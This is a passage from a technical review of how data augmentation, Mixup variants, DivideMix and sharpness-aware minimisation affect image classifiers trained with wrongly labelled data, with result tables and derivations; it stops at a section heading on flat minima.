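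Combining crops with AutoAugment or Mixup raised accuracy at the last epoch by much more than the sum of their separate gains. Crops alone raised it by 9.0 points and AutoAugment alone by 1.4, but together they raised it by 38.5, an interaction of +28.1 points. For crops and Mixup, the interaction was +19.6 points. Both interactions were only +0.2 points at the best epoch, but the combinations prevented most of the fall in accuracy after it.

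One likely reason is the number of different versions of each image. The usual CIFAR crop pads each side of the image by four pixels and cuts out a 32×32-pixel square, which allows 81 positions. Over 200 epochs, each crop would appear two or three times, and nearly identical crops would appear far more often. Adding a random rotation or colour change multiplies the number of versions, so the network is rarely trained on the same pixels with the same wrong label.

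Augmentation may only delay memorisation. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained five kinds of network with fresh crops and flips every epoch, and all five still fitted every randomly labelled automobile. Their dataset had only about 6,000 images and they used no weight decay, which makes memorisation easier. The strongest combinations in the table still finished a few points below their peak, and longer training might have widened that gap.

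### How Mixup and CutMix act on wrong labels

Mixup draws a random blending weight for each pair of images, and the setting α controls the distribution of these weights. At α = 1, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. At α = 32, about 95% of the weights lie between 0.38 and 0.62, so nearly every training image is an almost even blend.

If a cat image labelled "dog" is given a weight of 0.6 and blended with a correctly labelled truck, the target is 60% dog and 40% truck. In the next epoch, the same cat is blended with another image at another weight. To memorise the wrong label, the network has to recognise this particular cat in many different blends. Learning what cats look like in general is easier, because it helps with every blend that contains a cat.

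Mixup leaves the total weight on wrong labels unchanged. If 20% of labels are wrong, wrong labels still receive 20% of the target weight on average, although 36% of random pairs contain at least one wrong label. The benefit must come from making individual labels harder to fit.

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, tested this directly by measuring how many of the real and corrupted training labels a network had fitted after 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. The table converts their error rates to accuracies:

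| Noise | Training | Best | Last | Real labels fitted | Corrupted labels fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Standard | 81.2 | 55.4 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| 50% | Mixup, α = 32 | 88.7 | 87.3 | 94.2 | 14.3 |
| 80% | Standard | 63.5 | 26.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| 80% | Dropout | 69.1 | 64.9 | 70.2 | 13.6 |
| 80% | Mixup, α = 32 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 81.1 | 14.6 |
| 80% | Mixup and dropout | 76.0 | 75.2 | 80.3 | 12.3 |

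If a corrupted label can be the true one by chance, a perfect classifier would match about 10% of the corrupted labels, so 14.6% indicates very little memorisation. Dropout limited memorisation just as well, but the network fitted fewer of the real labels. These results use the best of several settings for each technique, so they probably slightly overstate how well each one works.

Mixup added 11 points to best accuracy here at 80% noise, compared with 3 points when Pereira and colleagues added it to random crops. They used Mixup's default settings, which are probably weaker than α = 32. Their weight decay of 0.0005 may also have been too high for Mixup, because the two regularisers partly replace each other. On clean CIFAR-10 labels, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found that Mixup cut test error from 5.53% to 4.24% with a weight decay of 0.0001, but only from 5.18% to 4.68% with 0.0005.

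A network can also retain information about individual images without predicting their wrong labels. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every image an extra random label and trained a separate output layer to predict it from the network's internal features. This layer did not influence the rest of the network. Stronger Mixup lowered the layer's accuracy, but much of the memorisation remained even at α = 10.

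They then penalised the network whenever the extra layer succeeded. This substantially improved test accuracy when they trained from random weights on ImageNet with added label noise, but reduced it on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. They suggest that when there are few images per class, details of individual images can help the network recognise similar new ones. A regulariser that suppresses memorisation may therefore improve accuracy when labels are wrong but reduce it when they are correct.

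Mixup can also introduce label errors, because a blend of two images may look like neither of their classes, or like a third one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 labels without other augmentation for up to 1,600 epochs. Test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs with Mixup, but not without it. They attribute the decline to the networks learning the clean patterns first and then fitting the errors in the blended labels, as with ordinary label noise. With crops and flips, the decline started much later, even though the researchers trained on only a tenth of the images. This fits the finding that Mixup protects accuracy late in training far better when combined with crops.

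CutMix has a similar effect on the labels. If a patch from a mislabelled cat image covers 30% of a truck image, the wrong label makes up 30% of the target, and the patch changes in size and position each time. Unlike Mixup, CutMix hides part of the underlying image completely. That may be why its best accuracy was higher than Mixup's in all eight CIFAR settings when Pereira and colleagues used each technique alone. Cutout, which hides part of the image but leaves the label unchanged, came within a point of CutMix on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise (49.6% against 50.2%). With crops added, CutMix led Mixup by less than 2 points in that setting.

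### Too much distortion

Using all the basic transformations together nearly eliminated the late fall in accuracy, but only because the network learned almost nothing. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. At 20% noise, it reached 64.7%, about 8 points below the network with no augmentation.

The combination includes inverted colours, reduced colour depth and several geometric changes, which together can hide the features that images of a class share. The network needs those features to learn the correct labels, and losing them matters more at high noise, when fewer labels are correct. For MNIST, Pereira and colleagues left out six of the transformations, including reduced colour depth. Combining the rest raised best accuracy from 98.3% to 98.6% at 20% noise but cut it from 73.0% to 34.4% at 90% noise.

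Which augmentations help also depends on the images. Random crops raised MNIST accuracy at 90% noise from 73.0% to 95.2%. Horizontal flips slightly reduced MNIST accuracy at every noise rate, presumably because a mirrored digit is often not a valid digit.

### AutoAugment with and without DivideMix

Pereira and colleagues also added AutoAugment to DivideMix, which already uses crops, flips and Mixup. On CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, this raised DivideMix's best accuracy from 93.08% to 94.18%. In the closest comparison, adding AutoAugment to a standard network with crops and Mixup raised its best accuracy from 61.64% to 65.08%.

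AutoAugment raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points on the standard network and by 1.1 with DivideMix, so the two methods together gained 2.3 points less than the sum of their separate gains. But DivideMix left far fewer errors to remove, and AutoAugment removed 16% of them, compared with 9% of the standard network's errors.

The same reversal appears in two of the other six settings:

| Dataset and noise | Points gained: standard | Points gained: DivideMix | Errors removed: standard | Errors removed: DivideMix |
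|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | 3.2 | 0.5 | 14% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | 3.4 | 1.1 | 9% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2% | 13% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | 3.7 | 0.9 | 8% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% symmetric | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6% | 8% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% symmetric | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 6.0 | 4.8 | 11% | 12% |

Augmentation gained the standard network more points than DivideMix in five of the seven settings. It removed a larger share of DivideMix's errors than of the standard network's in five settings, but only three settings show both results. DivideMix's larger proportional reduction in errors appears mainly at higher noise. This may be because augmentation also improves how DivideMix separates and relabels images, which matters more when many labels are wrong.

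The comparison is not exact, because the DivideMix runs also used flips, a second network, 100 more epochs and a drop in the learning rate. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The DivideMix gains might also have been larger with weak augmentation during warm-up. On CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, Nishi and colleagues reported 66.4% accuracy with weak augmentation during warm-up and 61.8% with strong augmentation. DivideMix with AutoAugment reached 59.0% here, which is closer to their result for strong augmentation.

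### A reversal on Clothing1M

Replacing Mixup with CutMix and adding AutoAugment gave the best DivideMix results in every CIFAR setting. On Clothing1M, the same change gave the worst result. These networks started from ImageNet weights, so the figures are not evidence about training from scratch:

| Training on Clothing1M, pretrained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard, no augmentation | 70.30 |
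| Standard, crop, CutMix and AutoAugment | 71.85 |
| DivideMix with Mixup | 74.32 |
| DivideMix with Mixup and AutoAugment | 75.12 |
| DivideMix with CutMix | 72.63 |
| DivideMix with CutMix and AutoAugment | 69.95 |

AutoAugment raised the Mixup version's score by 0.8 points but lowered the CutMix version's by 2.7, leaving the CutMix version below a standard network with no augmentation. This experiment differed from the CIFAR experiments in its pretraining, larger photographs and real labelling errors, so the cause is unclear. An augmentation chosen on CIFAR may not suit another dataset.

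### A theory that augmentation does harm

Augmentation rarely lowered best accuracy in Pereira and colleagues' CIFAR experiments. Across 30 augmentations and combinations on the standard network and eight noise settings, best accuracy was below the baseline in only 14 of about 240 comparisons. Eight of those 14 came from using all the basic transformations together. But Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, read the study's results as showing that augmentation lowers accuracy in most cases. They argue that the risks of augmenting noisy data may outweigh the benefits, and present proofs but no experiments of their own. The only real-world noise in Pereira and colleagues' study is in Clothing1M, where they used pretrained networks.

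The theory compares the best classifiers for the noisy and clean labels, assuming unlimited data. Augmentation helps if it brings their predictions closer together and does harm if it moves them further apart. Under symmetric noise below the 90% limit for ten classes, the two classifiers already choose the same class for every image, so augmentation would have no difference to reduce. The gains on CIFAR come largely from reducing the network's memorisation of a limited set of images, which this comparison leaves out.

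Zheng and Teng give a sufficient condition for harm. In its simplest form, it is

Δ/r ≥ (σD + ε)/M.

Here Δ is the average distance that augmentation moves an image, and r is the distance beyond which a classifier's prediction becomes wrong. D is an upper limit on the difference between the noisy and clean classifiers without augmentation, and σ limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction. ε is the lowest loss on the augmented noisy data, and M is the highest possible loss. Put simply, augmentation does harm if it moves images too far.

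This agrees with the failure of the all-transformations run, but distance is a poor measure of how much an image has changed, and no single distance r separates harmless changes from harmful ones. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes almost every pixel value but usually leaves the class obvious, while a change too small to notice can alter a network's prediction.

A second condition is supposed to identify when augmentation helps. For classifier outputs between 0 and v, it requires one average distance between predictions to exceed another by at least

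K = average output on original images + average output on augmented images + 2v.

Each distance lies between 0 and v, so their difference is at most v. K is at least 2v, so the condition cannot hold when v is positive, although Zheng and Teng call it loose. The theory therefore gives no usable test for when augmentation helps.

They claim more broadly that augmentation loosens generalisation bounds, which limit the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data. Augmentation adds a term σΔ to their bound, plus a second term that shrinks as the dataset grows. They conclude that augmentation makes learning less stable.

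A method with a looser error bound can still be more accurate. If one proof guarantees an error of at most 60% and another at most 80%, the actual errors could be 50% and 30%. The bound here also limits how far the training loss can exceed the expected loss, whereas memorisation pushes the training loss below it. σΔ grows with any change to the pixels, so random crops also loosen the bound, yet they added 17 points to best accuracy at 80% noise.

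### Choosing which images to mix

Ordinary Mixup pairs images at random, whereas *SelectMix* (2025) uses predictions to decide which images to mix. Liu, Li and colleagues split the training set into several parts and predict each image's label with a model trained on the other parts. If the prediction disagrees with the given label, they mix the image with one from the predicted class and divide the target between the two labels. They leave the other images unmixed.

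If a cat is labelled "dog" but the network predicts "cat", its partner is another cat, so the blend shows only cats. The target still contains some "dog", but less than before. The paper's diagram and theory use this version, but one of its formulas takes the partner from the labelled class instead.

They also tested a simpler method that replaces every given label with the model's prediction and then applies ordinary Mixup. On CIFAR-10, the results were:

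| Method | 40% symmetric: best | Last | 60% symmetric: best | Last | 80% symmetric: best | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Mixup | 83.0 | 64.9 | 74.9 | 42.2 | 31.8 | 17.5 |
| Mixup | 84.4 | 69.5 | 80.2 | 48.0 | 56.9 | 21.6 |
| Replaced labels and Mixup | 90.0 | 89.9 | 84.7 | 84.0 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| SelectMix | 91.3 | 91.0 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 44.4 | 42.1 |

At 60% noise, SelectMix's last accuracy was 37 points higher than Mixup's. Replacing the labels accounts for 36 of those points, and choosing the images to mix added about 1. The pattern was similar for the noisiest human labels in CIFAR-10N, where last accuracy was 68.3% with Mixup, 88.0% with replaced labels and 90.2% with SelectMix.

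At 80% noise, SelectMix had higher accuracy than Mixup at the end of training, but its best accuracy during training was 12 points lower. Corrupted labels in these experiments always differ from the true class, so only 20% of the labels are correct. The initial model therefore probably makes many mistakes, which SelectMix builds into its targets. Mixup doesn't depend on an initial model, and stopping it at the right epoch would have given a better classifier than SelectMix.

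Liu, Li and colleagues motivate their method with an earlier finding that Mixup lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by 12 points at 40% symmetric noise, but in their own experiments Mixup raised best accuracy by 1.4 points and last accuracy by 4.6. They also describe the extra computation as negligible, but making the initial predictions requires training several additional models. With five parts, each model trains on 80% of the images, so training all five for the usual number of epochs would take as much computation as four ordinary runs.

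## Sharpness-aware minimisation on CIFAR-10 with flipped labels

Augmentation hinders memorisation by changing the images, whereas sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes only how the optimiser computes each step. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) proposed SAM as a general regulariser in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, but its largest gains came on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels. They designed it to find flat minima, though later researchers have questioned whether flatness explains those gains.

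### Two gradient steps

Ordinary training looks for weights **w** with a low training loss L(**w**). SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. It minimises

the largest value of L(**w** + **ε**) over all shifts **ε** of length at most ρ.

The sharpness of the loss at **w** is this largest value minus L(**w**). Foret and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the loss on new data is very probably no higher than this largest value plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to ρ.

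Searching for the worst shift at every step would be slow, so SAM treats the loss near **w** as a straight slope. The worst shift then points directly uphill:

**ε** = ρ**g**/‖**g**‖, where **g** is the gradient of the batch's loss at **w**.

The optimiser computes the gradient **g** at **w**, moves to **w** + **ε** and computes the gradient again there. It then goes back to **w** and takes its step with the second gradient. Because each step needs two gradients, it takes about twice as much computation as a step of SGD.

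In a simple case with one positive weight w and loss ½aw², the ordinary gradient is aw and SAM's is a(w + ρ). The extra term, aρ, grows with the curvature a, so SAM is less likely to settle in a narrow minimum.

A batch can share one shift, or smaller groups of images within it can each have their own. Foret and colleagues found that smaller groups tended to give better test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The extreme version, 1-SAM, gives every example its own shift:

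**w** ← **w** − η × average of ∇ℓ_i(**w** + **ε**_i), with **ε**_i = ρ∇ℓ_i(**w**)/‖∇ℓ_i(**w**)‖,

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i and η is the learning rate. 1-SAM is slow because each image needs its own copy of the shifted weights. It also works badly with batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in the batch.

### Results at four noise rates

Foret and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels randomly flipped. Their other CIFAR runs used at least flips and padded crops, and these runs probably did too. They also tested a bootstrapped version of SAM and of Mixup, which trains one network as usual, replaces the labels with its predictions, and trains a second network from scratch on those. The test accuracies were:

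| Noise | SGD | Mixup | Mixup, bootstrapped | SAM | SAM, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 93.4 | 94.2 |
| 60% | 48.2 | 83.8 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 91.8 |
| 80% | 26.2 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 |

SAM's lead over SGD grows from 10 percentage points at 20% noise to 52 at 80%. Much of this lead probably comes from the epoch at which accuracy was measured. If a redrawn label can be the true one, the share of correct labels is 82%, 64%, 46% and 28% at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% noise. The SGD accuracies are close to these shares, as were those of the networks described earlier that had finished memorising. At 80% noise, plain cross-entropy reached 62.9% at its best epoch in the results that Nishi and colleagues reprint. SAM's lead over that figure would be 15 points.

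Mixup is a stronger baseline. SAM still led by 2 to 8 points when Foret and colleagues used the best of four Mixup settings at each noise rate. But they also quote higher Mixup results from earlier work, which reduce the lead to between 1.0 and 3.7 points.

Of the noise-robust methods compared, only MentorMix, which combines Mixup with a learned weighting of the examples, did better than SAM used without bootstrapping. It reached 81.0% accuracy at 80% noise. The comparison leaves out DivideMix, for which Li and colleagues reported 93.2% at the same nominal noise rate with a different network.

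### Choosing the radius

The results depend heavily on ρ. Foret and colleagues used 0.1 at most noise rates and 0.05 at 80%, where training was more stable with a smaller shift. They chose these values by testing bootstrapped SAM on clean validation images. Their caption calls the results accuracies, but the numbers are clearly error rates, which the table below converts:

| ρ | 20% noise | 40% | 60% | 80% |
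|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 68.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 |
| 0.02 | 87.2 | 72.2 | 51.1 | 26.9 |
| 0.05 | 88.4 | 74.4 | 52.9 | 79.0 |
| 0.1 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 91.3 | 43.9 |
| 0.2 | 94.7 | 92.6 | 76.7 | 22.9 |
| 0.5 | 82.4 | 59.1 | 19.9 | 10.1 |

At 60% noise, doubling ρ from 0.05 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 53% to 91%. This jump suggests that the network memorises the labels within 200 epochs unless ρ exceeds some threshold. If ρ is much too large, the network learns little. At 80% noise, only one of the tested values of ρ worked well.

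SAM delays memorisation but does not prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 60% label noise in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. SAM gave clearly lower test error than SGD, but it too began to fit the wrong labels later in training, and its test error rose. They conclude that SAM needs early stopping, which Foret and colleagues provided implicitly by training for only 200 epochs. *On Statistical Properties of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Behdin and Mazumder, 2023) also reports that both SAM and SGD overfitted late in training, and that they overfitted more at higher noise.

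More recent experiments also favour SAM on CIFAR-10, but not on CIFAR-100. *Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2025) reports 28.91% accuracy for SGD and about 70% for SAM on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, SAM did worse than SGD, probably because it had trouble converging. A smaller ρ might have helped, as it did for Foret and colleagues. *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) reports the same pattern, but its SGD figure is also exactly 28.91%, so the two papers may share baseline runs and not be independent evidence.

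### Reweighting in a linear model

Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, asked which part of SAM's update helps with wrong labels. They studied 1-SAM, the version with the largest gains, and began with two classes. The label t is +1 or −1, and the sign of the network's output f is its prediction. The step that lowers the loss on one example is then

−∇ℓ = t × σ(−tf) × ∇f, where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)).

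The factor σ(−tf), which Baek and colleagues call the logit scale, is the probability that the network gives to the class other than the label. It scales the example's gradient, like the factor **p** − **y** in the earlier account of early learning. The other factor, ∇f, is the Jacobian, which describes how the output changes with each weight. SAM evaluates both factors at the shifted weights.

In a linear model, f = **w**·**x**, so the Jacobian is simply **x** and the shift cannot change it. Any benefit must come from the logit scale. The shift for an example is −ρt**x**/‖**x**‖, which lowers its margin z = tf by C = ρ‖**x**‖. The gradient therefore grows by the factor

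r(z) = σ(C − z)/σ(−z) = (1 + e^z)/(1 + e^(z−C)).

The derivative of r is e^z(1 − e^(−C))/(1 + e^(z−C))², which is positive whenever C is, so among examples of equal length, 1-SAM gives the largest boost to those the model already fits best. The factor is close to 1 for an example with a very negative margin and approaches e^C as the margin grows.

When C = 1, the logit scale of an example with margin 3 rises from 0.047 to 0.119, which multiplies its gradient by 21.09/8.39, or about 2.5. For an example with margin −3, the logit scale rises from 0.953 to 0.982, which multiplies the gradient by 1.050/1.018, or about 1.03. After early learning, most correct labels have positive margins and most wrong ones have negative margins, so the correct labels gain more influence.

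The earlier example of 80 correctly and 20 wrongly labelled images shows how this affects the total push from each group:

| Probability of the true class | SGD: correct | SGD: wrong | 1-SAM, C = 1: correct | 1-SAM, C = 1: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 58.5 | 14.6 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 16 | 32.4 | 18.3 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 18 | 18.6 | 19.2 |

The gradients from correct and wrong labels now balance when the probability of the true class is about 0.90 instead of 0.80. 1-SAM delays this balance mainly by strengthening the gradients from correct labels, whereas generalised cross-entropy weakens those from wrong labels. Because the strengthening depends only on the margin, 1-SAM also applies it to wrong labels once the model has fitted them.

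As ρ grows without limit, every logit scale approaches 1, and all examples have equal weight in the gradient. The gradient then no longer depends on the predictions, as with the unhinged loss described earlier. Baek and colleagues show that, in their artificial data, this update points towards the best possible classifier as the dataset grows.

The linear model was tested on 500 training examples with 1,000 features, only one of which was informative, and 40% of the labels were wrong. The highest test accuracy during training rose steadily as ρ increased from 0 to 0.18. Using the same shift for all examples brought little benefit unless ρ was very large. A shared shift changes each example's margin by a different amount, depending partly on that example's loss, so it does not reliably favour well-fitted examples.

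### Separating the two factors in a deep network

For a deep network, the shift changes the Jacobian as well. Baek and colleagues therefore built two hybrids of 1-SAM. One uses the shifted weights only for the logit scale and the other only for the Jacobian. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong and recorded the best test accuracy:

| Method | Best accuracy | Gain over SGD |
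|---|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48 | – |
| Shifted logit scale only | 54.13 | 1.65 |
| Shifted Jacobian only | 69.17 | 16.69 |
| 1-SAM | 69.47 | 16.99 |
| SGD with penalties on last-layer weights and activations | 60.8 | 8.3 |

The shifted Jacobian alone gives 98% of 1-SAM's gain, and the shifted logit scale alone gives 10%. The reweighting from the linear model also occurs in the ResNet, where the shift increases the logit scale more for correct labels than for wrong ones, but it has little effect on accuracy at the best ρ for 1-SAM. The pattern was similar in two much smaller networks, one of them a two-layer linear network.

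This is strong evidence because it comes from changing the training procedure rather than from a correlation. An explanation based only on the linear model would have predicted the opposite result. According to Baek and colleagues, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier proposed such an explanation for neural networks.

### From the Jacobian to two penalties

A two-layer linear network is the simplest case in which the Jacobian depends on the weights. Its output is f = **v**·**z**, where **z** = W**x** contains the activations between the layers. The Jacobian has two parts:

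- for the first layer, W, it is **vx**ᵀ;
- for the last layer, **v**, it is **z**.

The norm of the full Jacobian is J = √(‖**z**‖² + ‖**x**‖²‖**v**‖²). 1-SAM moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, so it shifts W by −ρt**vx**ᵀ/J and **v** by −ρt**z**/J.

At the shifted weights, the first-layer part of the Jacobian becomes (**v** − ρt**z**/J)**x**ᵀ. Multiplying this by t and the original logit scale s = σ(−tf), and using t² = 1, gives the update direction

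s(t**v** − ρ**z**/J)**x**ᵀ = ordinary SGD direction − (ρs/J)**zx**ᵀ.

The matrix **zx**ᵀ is the gradient of ½‖**z**‖² with respect to W, so the extra term shrinks the activations, as a penalty on their size would.

For the last layer, the shifted Jacobian is **z** − ρt‖**x**‖²**v**/J, and the update direction is

s(t**z** − ρ‖**x**‖²**v**/J) = ordinary SGD direction − (ρs‖**x**‖²/J)**v**.

This extra term acts like weight decay on **v**. The penalties only approximate ordinary ones, because their strength varies with s and J. Since s is near 1 when the network confidently disagrees with a label, the penalties act most strongly on high-loss examples, which include many of the mislabelled ones.

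Training a ResNet-18 with SAM also reduced the size of its last hidden activations and last-layer weights. Baek and colleagues trained with SGD plus explicit penalties on both, which gave about half of 1-SAM's gain. They suggest the penalties help by keeping the network's outputs small, much as logit clipping does. Correctly labelled examples then still have a noticeable loss after the network has learned them, so they continue to contribute to the gradient.

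The other half of the gain, nearly 9 points, remains unexplained. The derivation covers only the last two layers of a network without nonlinearities, while 1-SAM shifts the weights of every layer in the ResNet.

### A smaller gain with the usual regularisers

Baek and colleagues used no augmentation and kept the learning rate at 0.01 throughout. They replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation, which works on one image at a time. They used weight decay but none of the other ordinary regularisers discussed above. They tuned the learning rate for SGD, then chose ρ for SAM, and reported scores from the best epoch.

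These choices produced a weak baseline. The SGD network reached 52.5% accuracy at 30% noise, while Pereira and colleagues' unaugmented network reached about 73% at a nominal 20%. 1-SAM's 69.5% is also below that figure. Some of its gain is unrelated to wrong labels, because SAM beat SGD by 8 points on clean labels. The explicit penalties added only about 1 point on clean labels, so their benefit is more specific to label noise.

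*Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels Through Gradient Down-weighting* (Luong, Nguyen-Quang and colleagues, 2026) compared SAM and SGD under more usual conditions, with image crops and flips, weight decay and a learning rate that dropped twice. On CIFAR-100 with 25% or 50% symmetric noise, SAM's best accuracy across four networks was only 1.8 to 2.8 points above SGD's, or 5% to 8% fewer errors. With clean labels and a ResNet-18, SAM gained 1.1 points and made 5% fewer errors than SGD.

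At the best epoch, SAM helped only slightly more with wrong labels than with correct ones. The comparison with Baek and colleagues is indirect, because the dataset differs and SAM is used in its standard form, with one shift per batch. But it suggests that augmentation and a learning-rate schedule already provide much of the benefit that 1-SAM gave the unregularised network. SAM's much larger lead in Foret and colleagues' table probably comes mainly from delaying the fall in accuracy after the peak.

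### Neurons that stop learning random detail

In *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation, based on which neurons learn from an image. They analysed a two-layer convolutional network on artificial images made of several patches. One patch contains a signal that identifies the true class, and the others contain random noise. A small share p of the labels is flipped. The noise patches don't help the network classify new images, but it can use them to memorise individual training examples, including those with wrong labels.

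In this network, a neuron learns from a patch only if its response to the patch is positive. If a neuron supporting the labelled class responds positively to an image's random patch, SGD strengthens that response, which helps the network memorise the image. Chen and colleagues proved that, with a suitable ρ, SAM's shift makes the response negative. The neuron is then inactive on that patch when SAM computes its second gradient, so it learns nothing from the patch in that step but continues to learn the signal.

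For SGD to generalise well, n‖**μ**‖⁴ must be large compared with dP⁴σ⁴, where n is the number of training examples, **μ** the signal, d the number of dimensions in a patch, P the number of patches and σ the size of the random variation. If d grows sixteenfold and nothing else changes, the signal must be twice as strong. If the signal is too weak, test error stays at least 10 percentage points above the minimum. With SAM, the required signal strength hardly depends on d.

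The theorem covers training that starts with SAM and then switches to SGD until the network has fitted every label, including the flipped ones. Test error still ends close to p, the lowest possible value when the test labels contain the same share of errors as the training labels. SAM usually behaves differently on CIFAR. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, test error rose once the SAM network began to fit wrong labels. The theorem also assumes a low noise rate, so it gives no guarantee at 60% or 80%.

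Chen and colleagues report no experiments with wrong labels. Their artificial dataset had 20 training examples with correct labels, and on CIFAR-10 they added random noise to the pixels. SAM outperformed SGD by 0.5 points on the original images and by 0.7 to 1.0 points on the noisy ones. Their proof shows one way SAM could prevent memorisation, but these small gains are weak evidence that this mechanism explains the results with flipped labels.

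Their account also implies that SAM matters most early in training. On ImageNet with clean labels, starting SAM after 10% of training gave 77.1% accuracy and starting it after 90% gave 76.6%, at the best of three radii. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found almost the reverse on clean CIFAR labels. Using SAM only near the end gave a significant improvement, while switching from SAM to SGD within the first 70% of training on CIFAR-100 left no benefit. With many wrong labels, SAM would presumably have to start before the network memorises them, but neither experiment tested this.

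### Down-weighting individual gradient elements

Luong and colleagues asked why 1-SAM slows memorisation even though it increases the gradients of wrong labels as well as correct ones, which the linear account does not explain. Their explanation is that the two gradients partly cancel. When two images of the same class share a feature and one has the wrong label, they push the weight for that feature in opposite directions. After early learning, the push from the wrong label is stronger, but SAM increases the push from the correct label by more, so the net push shrinks.

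In the earlier example, with C = 1 and a model equally confident about the true class of both images, the push from the correct label rises from 0.047 to 0.119 and the push from the wrong label rises from 0.953 to 0.982. The difference between them falls by about 5%, from 0.905 to 0.863. This is the reweighting Baek and colleagues described, measured on a single weight.

Luong and colleagues proved that the total always shrinks if z₁ > z₂ − C, where z₁ and z₂ are the scores of the correctly and wrongly labelled images. A more negative score means more confidence in the image's true class. The condition fails if the model is much more confident about the correctly labelled image. With scores of −3 and −1 and C = 1, the total grows by 11%. Such a gap is likely to appear as the model begins to memorise the wrong label, so in the linear model the protection can then disappear.

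Their evidence from deep networks comes from CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise. In three architectures, SAM shrank between 35% and 45% of the gradient's elements without changing their sign. The SGD gradient on these elements grew closer to the gradient from the mislabelled images alone, reaching a cosine similarity of about 0.7 late in training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random 40% of a gradient's elements would typically have a similarity of about 0.63 with the full gradient, and late in training most of the full gradient comes from wrong labels.

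Luong and colleagues provide better evidence with an intervention that restored the reduced elements to their SGD values and left the rest of SAM's update unchanged. By the end of training, the network had fitted nearly 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% for SAM, while its accuracy on correctly labelled images was similar. Reducing these elements is therefore important for slowing memorisation, whatever causes the reduction.

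They then proposed SANER (Sharpness-Aware Noise-Explicit Reweighting), which reduces the same elements further. At each step it compares SAM's gradient with the SGD gradient, element by element, and multiplies those that SAM has reduced by 1 − α. They used α = 0.5, which halves these elements, and introduced it gradually over the first 50 epochs. SAM already computes both gradients, so SANER needs no additional ones. These are the best accuracies of a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs:

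| Noise | CIFAR-10: SAM | CIFAR-10: SANER | CIFAR-100: SAM | CIFAR-100: SANER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% symmetric | 93.05 | 94.08 | 69.68 | 72.90 |
| 50% symmetric | 88.82 | 90.60 | 61.17 | 66.34 |
| 25% asymmetric | 94.75 | 94.83 | 71.57 | 74.64 |
| 50% asymmetric | 81.94 | 82.25 | 39.11 | 40.05 |
| 25% instance-dependent | 92.84 | 93.67 | 69.46 | 72.93 |
| 50% instance-dependent | 87.32 | 90.01 | 58.71 | 66.72 |

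SANER helped most on CIFAR-100, where it added 3 to 8 points in every setting except 50% asymmetric noise. With clean labels, it added only 0.02 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.44 on CIFAR-100, so most of its benefit is specific to label noise. It also beat SAM by about 4 points on Tiny-ImageNet (64-pixel images in 200 classes) with 25% of the labels wrong.

Part of SANER's lead over SAM comes from the choice of ρ. Luong and colleagues used 0.1 throughout, but SAM's accuracy was still rising at 0.2, the largest value they tried. At 25% symmetric noise, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 cut SANER's lead from 1.0 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and from 3.2 to 2.2 on CIFAR-100. Even at its worst ρ, SANER reached 72.1% on CIFAR-100, still above SAM's best result of 71.2%.

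SANER also makes the updates smaller, which could slow memorisation by itself. Halving the same number of randomly chosen elements would be a useful control. The theory concerns 1-SAM, but the training algorithm uses one shift per batch, which behaved very differently from 1-SAM in Baek and colleagues' linear experiments.

Gains from other variants of SAM have been less consistent. *VASSO* (2025) reports that steadying the shift from one batch to the next improved on SAM by up to 9.66 points when 75% of the labels were noisy. When Luong and colleagues tested this variant on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 25% and 50% noise, its best accuracy was 0.7 to 0.9 points below SAM's.

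### Flat minima as the explanation

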